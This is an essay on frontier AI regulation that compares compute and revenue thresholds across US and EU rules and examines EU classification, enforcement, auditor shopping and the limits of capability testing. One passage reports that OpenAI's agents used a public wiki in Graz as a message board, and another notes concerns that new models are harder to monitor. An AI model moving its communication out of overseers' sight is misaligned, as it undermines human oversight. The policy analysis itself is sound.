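| SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Not a large developer, so no audit |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Sent to committee, September 2025 | Must join federal testing before deployment |
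| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Outside: revenue below $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, July 2026 | Base tier |
| Anthropic's proposal | Published, June 2026 | Full duties: spending above $1 billion |

Each of these rules produces a clear result, but the results range from no duties to the full set. Nearly all of the difference comes from the money tests, because Larkspur is over every compute threshold in the table.

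Small changes in Larkspur's business could change its legal classification. A $25 million contract would bring its three-year revenue to $55 million, putting it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier and requiring annual audits, even though its model would be the same. If a company with $10 billion in revenue bought a controlling stake, Larkspur would count as large in California, because the law there includes affiliates' revenue. A minority investor's revenue would not be counted.

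Among these ten, only Anthropic's proposal would cover a rival with $2 billion in AI revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The rival's model might be more capable than Larkspur's if the company had better engineers or cleaner training data.

### What company size adds and whom it leaves out

Lawmakers include size tests to spare companies that would struggle with the cost of compliance. Revenue is also easy to verify, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. At 2024 prices, though, the compute threshold alone spared most of these companies. A training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, and a company that has or can borrow that much can probably afford to write a safety framework. The revenue test therefore made the most difference for well-funded companies with few sales, which were not the companies lawmakers meant to protect.

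That will change as computation gets cheaper and more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations. Some will be companies that really are small, and a size test will spare them a real burden. It may also exempt a dangerous model, because a model's usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on the size of its developer.

Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the risk from open-weight developers. A company that gives its model away may earn very little from it, while thousands of people run copies that the company can't recall. SB 53 would treat that company more leniently than one that sells access to an equally capable model and can switch it off.

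California uses a company's revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in February 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028. In those eleven months, it could grow very fast and release several models without publishing a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's status would depend on its figures on the first day of each month, although a newly qualifying company would still have 90 days to publish its framework.

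Whether a company is covered can also depend on how the law defines revenue. California counts gross revenue from any source, so a bank that trained one frontier model would be a large developer from the start. Anthropic would count only revenue from AI, so the bank would stay outside the rules unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The bank may be able to afford to comply, but Anthropic's definition is better for identifying companies whose main business is AI.

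### Who can move the line

A fixed number needs somebody with the power to change it, because chips and training methods keep improving.

| Rules | Who can change the figures | Procedure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Commerce Secretary | Regular updates | Either |
| SB 1047 | A state agency, for computation only | Regulation, yearly from 2027 | Either |
| SB 53 | The legislature | New law; official advice every year, first due by 1 January 2027 | Either |
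| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Secretary and Congress together | The Secretary proposes a rule and Congress enacts a joint resolution | Either |
| Great American AI Act | Congress | New law; official advice every year from 2028 | Either |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Regulation; review at least every two years | Up only |
| Anthropic's proposal | Left open | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year | Either |

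New York and Illinois set the figures in statute. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act.

Hawley and Blumenthal's procedure makes it hard for an official to extend the law without Congress's consent. It also makes the line very hard to correct, because a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. However, the Secretary can propose any definition, including one based on what a system can do. California's department has less freedom because it is supposed to favour definitions that developers can apply before training, when a model's abilities can't yet be tested.

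The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in algorithm and hardware efficiency. But the Act allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds. More efficient algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic writes that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that it may then make sense to add a capability threshold.

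Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, the longest the Under Secretary may wait between reviews. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that models well below the line had become dangerous, but only Congress could bring them under the act.

There is a reasonable case for letting the line move only upwards. A fixed line takes in more models every year as computation gets cheaper, so an official who couldn't raise it could end up with more models than the agency can examine properly. Barring the official from lowering it also reassures small companies that the agency won't keep expanding its own authority. But Congress could instead let the Under Secretary lower the line for a year, after which the change would lapse unless Congress approved it. That would give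 companies much of the same protection while still letting the government respond if the line were too high.

States could not easily make up for the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it targets. California could then no longer lower its own line to cover a dangerous model just below 10²⁶. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. The FRONTIER Act doesn't meet that condition, because its compute line is ten times higher.

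## The case for a ruling by an outside authority

A compute threshold will sometimes exclude a dangerous model that took little compute to train and include a mediocre one that took a lot. Supporters of an outside authority want someone with no financial stake in the decision to examine individual models and correct both kinds of error.

The EU has gone furthest with this idea. Its AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the European Commission can exempt a model above it or include one below it. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a developer doesn't face 27 national regulators with different views of the same model. The office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CMS's *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, so it can examine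 both a model and the chatbot that runs on it.

### How the EU classifies a model

The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech is one exception, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because it performs only one task.

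Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can raise or lower that figure, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The American official under the FRONTIER Act can only raise the figure in that law.

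Suppose a company approves a plan on 1 March to train a language model with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It must notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest, even if training hasn't started. Article 52's two-week limit runs from when the company knows that the model will pass the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method, which can start from the chips used or the model's design. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold should track its actual computation and notify the Commission if it passes the threshold.

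The company can enclose arguments that its model is an exception, for instance because the design is inefficient and the results are far below the best, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission wants to see benchmark scores, or forecasts of them, and advises companies to add anything else that affects what the model can do. It then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a high bar. Before rejecting them, it must send the company a draft decision and let it respond. The company can also see its file, and the final decision must include reasons.

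The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a powerful model from oversight. Safeguards help the company meet its duties but don't release it from them. This seems right, because a company could weaken a filter a month after using it to win an exemption.

A company that contests its model's classification still has the duties while the Commission decides. If training passes 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 May and the Commission accepts the company's case on 1 August, the company has the full duties for those three months. It must evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models with systemic risk also lose the paperwork exemptions available to other open-source developers.

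An exemption can end. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the exemption change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the original information was misleading. It can also designate the model later, even after accepting the company's arguments.

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model that falls below the computation threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the amount of computation is unknown, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces a recital from the Act's explanatory preamble that adds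 the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission is supposed to weigh all of these together, so a small model with powerful tools and millions of users could qualify.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reported that the Commission was still recruiting members after the panel's official start in August 2025. By November 2026 the panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and was meeting the Act's other advisory bodies. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate a model, but it does establish that officials were warned.

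After an ordinary designation, a company's duties begin when the Commission informs it. But if a company's model passed the compute threshold and the company didn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company, and the duties apply from the day the model passed the threshold. Otherwise, a company could delay its duties by failing to notify.

After an ordinary designation, the company must wait six months before it can ask the Commission to reassess the model. It needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months to try again. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that leading models can complete would grow roughly threefold to fourfold in six months. A model could easily fall well behind the frontier before the company could request a reassessment.

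Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list or announced a designation. With a published list, a researcher who noticed that a very capable model was missing could take the evidence to the scientific panel. Without one, nobody outside the Commission can easily tell which models have been left out.

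The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, did not change this procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a copy of the text as of 27 July that marks any changes made by the Omnibus, shows none. The Omnibus did postpone duties for "high-risk" systems, a separate category that covers uses such as hiring. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

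### What a judgement can correct

The EU's two routes should reduce both kinds of error. Suppose 10 of 40 general-purpose models need oversight. The compute threshold covers 12 models, including 8 of those 10, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. If the Commission then releases three of the four covered models that don't need oversight and designates one of the two that the threshold missed, both figures rise to 90%.

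Releasing a model from oversight is easier to get right than designating one, though. The maker of a harmless model has a reason to apply and the evidence to support its case. The maker of a dangerous model that the threshold doesn't cover has reason to stay silent, so the Commission has to find the model itself or wait for an expert or a whistleblower to report it. Its rulings will therefore probably do more to correct excessive oversight than to bring in missed models, although most people who want an outside authority are more worried about the missed models.

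A more basic problem is that the EU test ranks a model against its rivals, but danger doesn't depend only on rank. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. If a small company trained a model in 2028 that was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra was in 2026, and the leading models were by then far better, the company could argue that its model wasn't among the most advanced. But a hospital with unpatched computers would be in as much danger from it as from GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

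The argument from marginal risk is a reasonable defence of this. It holds that the weaker model adds little risk because an attacker in 2028 could use a better one. That is true only if attackers can get access to the better models' abilities. The leading companies might block hacking requests that the small company allows, or the small company might publish its model's parameters.

Ranking models helps people who want to oversee precursors, because the Act covers the best models whether or not anybody has shown them to be dangerous. A model that speeds up its maker's research would probably rank high enough to be covered, and nobody would need to wait for a hacking test.

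Narrow models can fall outside both routes. The guidelines exclude a model that only predicts weather or simulates physical systems, even one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that only designs proteins would probably be excluded for the same reason, so the Commission could not designate it no matter how much it could help someone make a weapon. Governor Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models therefore applies to the EU's law as well as California's.

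### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Until then it relied on companies' goodwill, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described how dependent this left the regulators. In May, OpenAI offered access to a model called GPT-5.5 Cyber. Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

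By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to the German news article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The new powers may have helped ENISA get this access, although OpenAI had been offering access before those powers existed.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

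Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described to Euractiv the questions the Commission had sent AI developers about their safety practices (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. It sent a second set of questions, about copyright, to more than 30 companies.

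Virkkunen said that some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Cornelißen notes that the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. If neither had, the companies with the most capable models may have faced the least formal questioning, though perhaps officials already had the answers. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

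A company faces no immediate fine for ignoring a first request, but it can be fined for ignoring a second. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false or misleading answers or for refusing to let it examine a model.

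The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It would normally talk to the company first and could make any commitments the company offered binding. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

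These are signs of an active regulator, but they give little evidence of whether it classifies models well, because the known requests concern what companies do once they are covered. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, infers that the AI Office expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the systemic-risk criteria. So in practice the developer still makes the first ruling, and the Commission has not yet publicly shown that it can find a model that its developer misclassified.

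### Forty people and no deadline

The obvious objection is that the authority won't know enough. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit's headcount and the recommended figure may not cover quite the same jobs, but they suggest a team about a quarter of the recommended size.

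Forty people could not give every new model the weeks of testing that OpenAI gave Astra, but classifying a model under EU law doesn't require that. Most models can be classified by their compute figure alone. The rest have to be compared with the most advanced models, which is much easier than working out whether a model could bring down a power grid. The AI Office can also bring in expertise. The European Commission (2025) describes a pool of outside experts who spent September 2024 to June 2025 developing ways to categorise models, and the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. A small staff is therefore less of a problem for classification than for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which can't be decided mainly from a number.

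Delay is a more serious problem. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a company's arguments. A slow answer hurts a company whose model is above the line, because its duties continue while it waits. When a model is below the line, the public suffers from the delay, because the duties begin only when the Commission tells the company of its decision. A very capable model below the line could be on sale for months while officials gathered evidence, and if its maker had published the parameters, a designation would come too late to contain it.

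EU lawmakers could narrow this gap by letting the Commission impose some duties provisionally, for perhaps 60 days, while it decides. A mistaken order would mean two months of extra work for the company. OpenAI introduced new restrictions within days of having doubts about Astra, and an authority that wants to replace the developer's judgement needs a way to act about as quickly.

### Whose data and whose definitions

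An outside authority is not fully independent if it relies on the company's figures. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

Suppose a company reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the 10²⁵ threshold. If an inspector can only estimate that the chips ran at 30% to 50% of full speed, the true figure could be from about 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and only the company's logs would resolve the uncertainty. The Commission can demand those logs, and a company that falsified them would risk a fine. But officials first need a reason to ask, and a reported figure just below the threshold is one of the few obvious reasons.

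Incident reports have the same weakness. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. The law requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did.

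Access to data may still not be enough if the company chose what to measure. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that some seemingly technical choices in safety testing are judgements about which mistake to prefer. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, though no rule required the company to do either.

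A company can change its model's classification by choosing how to count refusals. If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% when refusals count as successes and 40% when they count as failures. Only the first score crosses a 50% warning threshold.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such choices. Companies would remain free to choose but would explain each decision, so the office could compare them and notice outliers. That freedom makes sense for much of a safety report, but not for the EU's classification test, which depends on whether one model's abilities match another's. Nobody can determine that if the two companies count refusals differently, so the Commission itself should set the counting rule for classification.

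Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Resident inspectors would see the logs and abandoned tests as well as the final report. But they might come to share the laboratory's view of what is normal, so rotating them would help.

### Testing by invitation

Britain and the United States have so far relied mainly on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, both work with developers by agreement. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept the voluntary approach.

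Voluntary testing has advantages. It can begin before a legislature has agreed on a definition, and it can cover a model that no statute would reach. Developers may also speak more freely to testers who can't fine them. A careless sentence to the European Commission could cost a company 3% of its turnover, so lawyers will probably read every answer before it goes out.

But the developer decides which models the institute sees, and so sets the institute's remit. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Only days later, Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but a government can't plan its oversight around a company's intentions when they can change from week to week.

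Withholding even a few models from testing can greatly reduce the number of dangerous ones the institute catches. Suppose developers release ten models in a year, two of them dangerous, and the institute recognises a dangerous model nine times out of ten when it tests one. If the developers hold back one model at random, the institute catches 1.6 of the two on average. If they hold back one of the dangerous models, it catches 0.9 on average. In both cases the institute can truthfully report that it tested 90% of the year's models.

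Testing institutes would be much more useful for classifying models if a law gave them the right to see any model above a modest threshold, even without the power to block it. They would keep much of the informality that makes voluntary testing attractive, and a company could no longer avoid an awkward result by withholding the model.

### Choosing the auditor

Governments can also license private organisations to do the checking. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization", and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Private auditors could recruit specialists faster than a ministry, and several could work at once. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

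No auditor has to be dishonest for this to go wrong. Suppose a model belongs above a threshold, and each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of mistakenly placing it below. A company that hires one at random gets the mistaken result 20% of the time. A company that sounds out all five and hires the one most inclined to agree with it can get the result whenever at least one of them is mistaken:

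1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this kind of shopping. They would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships and require a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and an AI company. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could take away an auditor's accreditation. That threat would deter persistent leniency, but it would do less to deter a single deliberately lenient decision, which would look the same as an honest mistake.

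Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels by how much they can establish. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor has more access to confidential information and looks at the whole company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A licensed auditor today would therefore have much the same trouble with the developer's data as the AI Office, and fewer legal powers to overcome it.

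The EU is trying to control which evaluators may call themselves independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their expertise and on their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan at a workshop in July 2026, and some asked for clearer criteria on financial independence. Those criteria are the hardest to write because evaluators learn the work by testing leading models, which usually means having an agreement with their developers. A very strict standard could therefore exclude the people who know most.

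A simpler remedy would be for the authority to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. In the example above, random assignment would bring the chance of a mistaken result back down from 67% to 20%. Assigning two auditors, and treating the model as above the threshold if either auditor found that it was, would cut that to 4% if their mistakes were independent. But it would also double the number of audits, and the Commission's call for experienced evaluators ended with 20 organisations.

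## Whether tests can show that a model is below the line

Even an honest auditor with full access may be unable to classify a model, because tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer once without help, the testers know it has that ability, but if it fails 20 times, they know only that it failed with their instructions, tools and computing budget. Applying a capability threshold requires both kinds of finding, because dangerous models have to be placed above the line and harmless ones left below it.

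### One success and many failures

Failures do add up to evidence, but slowly. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that still fits the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 14%, and it takes about 300 straight failures to bring that limit down to 1%. Tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller. OpenAI's newest hacking test has 20 software flaws. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety document released with the model, describes a biological design task on which each model got eight attempts. A model that failed all eight could still have a success rate of up to 31%.

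That calculation assumes that a low score reflects low ability, which isn't always true. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5 had become worse at virology. It found that the model wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earn marks. Applying the 0.80 line mechanically to this task would have flagged only the older model.

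Successes also need checking, because the model may have memorised the answer or the test may be easier than the real task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 announces plans to drop an automated DNA-design test because the company increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. But testers at least have something specific to examine after a success, whereas after a failure they have to imagine everything else that somebody might try.

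Testers can most easily show that a model is below the threshold when it is far below it. A model that can't manage the first simple steps of a long task is unlikely to complete the rest, even with better instructions. As models improve, they stop failing at the easy steps and testers can no longer rely on those failures, a point Anthropic reached in 2025.

### The burden of proof

Suppose an oversight body tests 20 models and finds 11 clearly below its threshold, three clearly above it and six in doubt. On the same evidence, the body oversees three models if it treats each model as harmless until someone shows otherwise, and nine if it treats each as dangerous until someone shows otherwise.

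Anthropic chose the second default for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached the relevant threshold or that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains why Claude Opus 4 was released with these safeguards in May 2025, although the company had not determined that the model had reached the threshold. The company was worried that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

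In the opening of the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the company wrote that it could not clearly rule out the risk for Opus 4, although it had done so for every earlier model. It could still rule out the risk for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

The safeguards included filters that check the model's inputs and outputs as people use it, and more than 100 security controls against theft. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model's parameters. In the full report on the safeguards, Anthropic cited Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" on key tests. So the company had evidence that Opus 4 was better than its predecessors, and it accepted the burden of the safeguards without waiting for more evidence. Anthropic's decision to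 activate them is not evidence that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. In September 2026, discussing Mythos 5.1 and the equivalent threshold in its current policy, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes". It treats its strongest models as above the threshold and says it may spend less time on the question once the safeguards are in place. This is sensible for a company, since the answer would change little. But it means nobody may ever find out whether the original doubt was justified, which would be useful to know in the next doubtful case.

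### How OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra

For 25 days, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical hacking ability, and then it rated the model Critical. As with Opus 4, this uncertainty was enough to prompt precautions. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that they included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption for the model's parameters, and monitoring whenever the model worked as an agent.

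Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test couldn't measure how much more the model could do. Memorised answers might also have inflated the score. On the 20 more recent flaws in the replacement test, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found that Astra needed much less text to succeed.

But people already knew about those 20 flaws, and OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. The evidence directly relevant to that threshold is that Astra found two unreported flaws along the way and, in expert-led assessments, used new flaws to attack a well-defended browser and operating system.

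Even this evidence falls slightly short of the definition's wording, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", because success against a browser doesn't by itself show that a model could break into a power station's control system. OpenAI inferred the wider ability from a few impressive successes. That seems reasonable, and if the inference is wrong, the result is some unnecessary precautions. If the experts had found nothing, OpenAI would have had a much harder time showing that the model was below the line. Its evidence would have been a perfect score on a test it no longer trusted, very high scores on the replacement, and failures against two of the thousands of targets an attacker might choose.

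This kind of doubt is harder to settle in biology because laboratory tests are slow and nobody can ethically test the final step of an attack.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the largest attempt so far to measure how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

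Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

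Some of the other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

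The top of that range makes an effect of more than about 2.6 times unlikely. Whether this puts the models below the threshold depends on what the threshold means. Anthropic's current version covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but its definition gives no figure. If making success 1.4 times as likely is significant help, the trial gives some reason to think the models were above the threshold, but if it takes a threefold increase, they were probably below. The models in the trial included Anthropic's Opus 4 series, so the trial tested the doubt from May 2025 fairly directly, but it did not resolve it.

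The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. But a determined attacker could work more than four hours a day and would probably learn to get more out of the models than the participants did; two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

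The results are also for models that are now more than a year old. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a virology test where experts average 22%, but that score doesn't show how well a beginner would do with the model's help. The organisers had chosen the 2025 models partly for their strong scores on such tests, and the participants still rated YouTube as more helpful than any of them.

### Replacing the world's best biologists

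Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. In June Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below this threshold but "near the border". It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and materially improve the team's chances. A model that only helps experts, without replacing them, can therefore add considerable risk and still be below the threshold.

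Some of the evidence comes from exercises in which small teams use the model for 16 hours to solve a hard but beneficial biological problem. If non-specialists do as well as specialists, the model may be supplying the expertise they lack.

| Model | Exercise | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease | Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams |
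| Mythos 5.1, September | Five biologists work on the same problem | Specialists score slightly higher, but graders can't reliably tell the two groups' work apart |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Two other problems, with 16 participants on each | No report scores above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

With only six teams, the non-specialists would take the top two places by chance about one time in five if both kinds of team were equally good. The June result is therefore consistent with the worrying possibility that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but also with a modest advantage that didn't show up that day. Individual opinions also varied widely. Two chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero for usefulness.

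Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes, but it still added filters that restrict advanced biology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company continues to offer two forms of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. This is a good way to handle misuse by customers when a model is borderline, but it does less to address theft. In June, Anthropic thought that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

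In November Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one exercise, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in time without the model. But the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

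These results are good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is a useful research assistant with poor judgement, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded team could do with it in six months, which is closer to what the threshold describes.

Mowshowitz agrees with the ruling but wants to know what score would have changed it. He also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and he isn't convinced this testing method would reveal the change in advance. Both complaints seem fair. Anthropic can't easily set a score for an exercise whose problem keeps changing, and the 72.5 working days that graders estimated for Mythos 5's rice problem can't be compared with the 15 for Mythos 5.2. But it could use one problem for every model and announce beforehand which feasibility score would count as crossing the line.

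### Asking the staff

Anthropic's other difficult threshold is about AI research. No benchmark can show directly whether a model could replace the company's own scientists and engineers, so in 2026 Anthropic has based its judgement partly on staff surveys. METR criticised the survey behind the February risk report as too small and too coarse.

A larger survey would help, but only to a limited extent. Staff know what their jobs involve and where a model fails, so they are good at spotting its weaknesses, but they may be worse at judging its overall effect. In the novice trial, people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Yet the two groups completed the core tasks at about the same rate.

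Averages can also hide the most important answer. If 19 out of 20 researchers say that a model can't do their work and one says that it can, that one may be mistaken or may have found a much better way to use the model. An assessor should watch that person work before counting the result as 95% against. A survey of opinions is therefore a poor way to rule a model out, as is a short run of failed tests.

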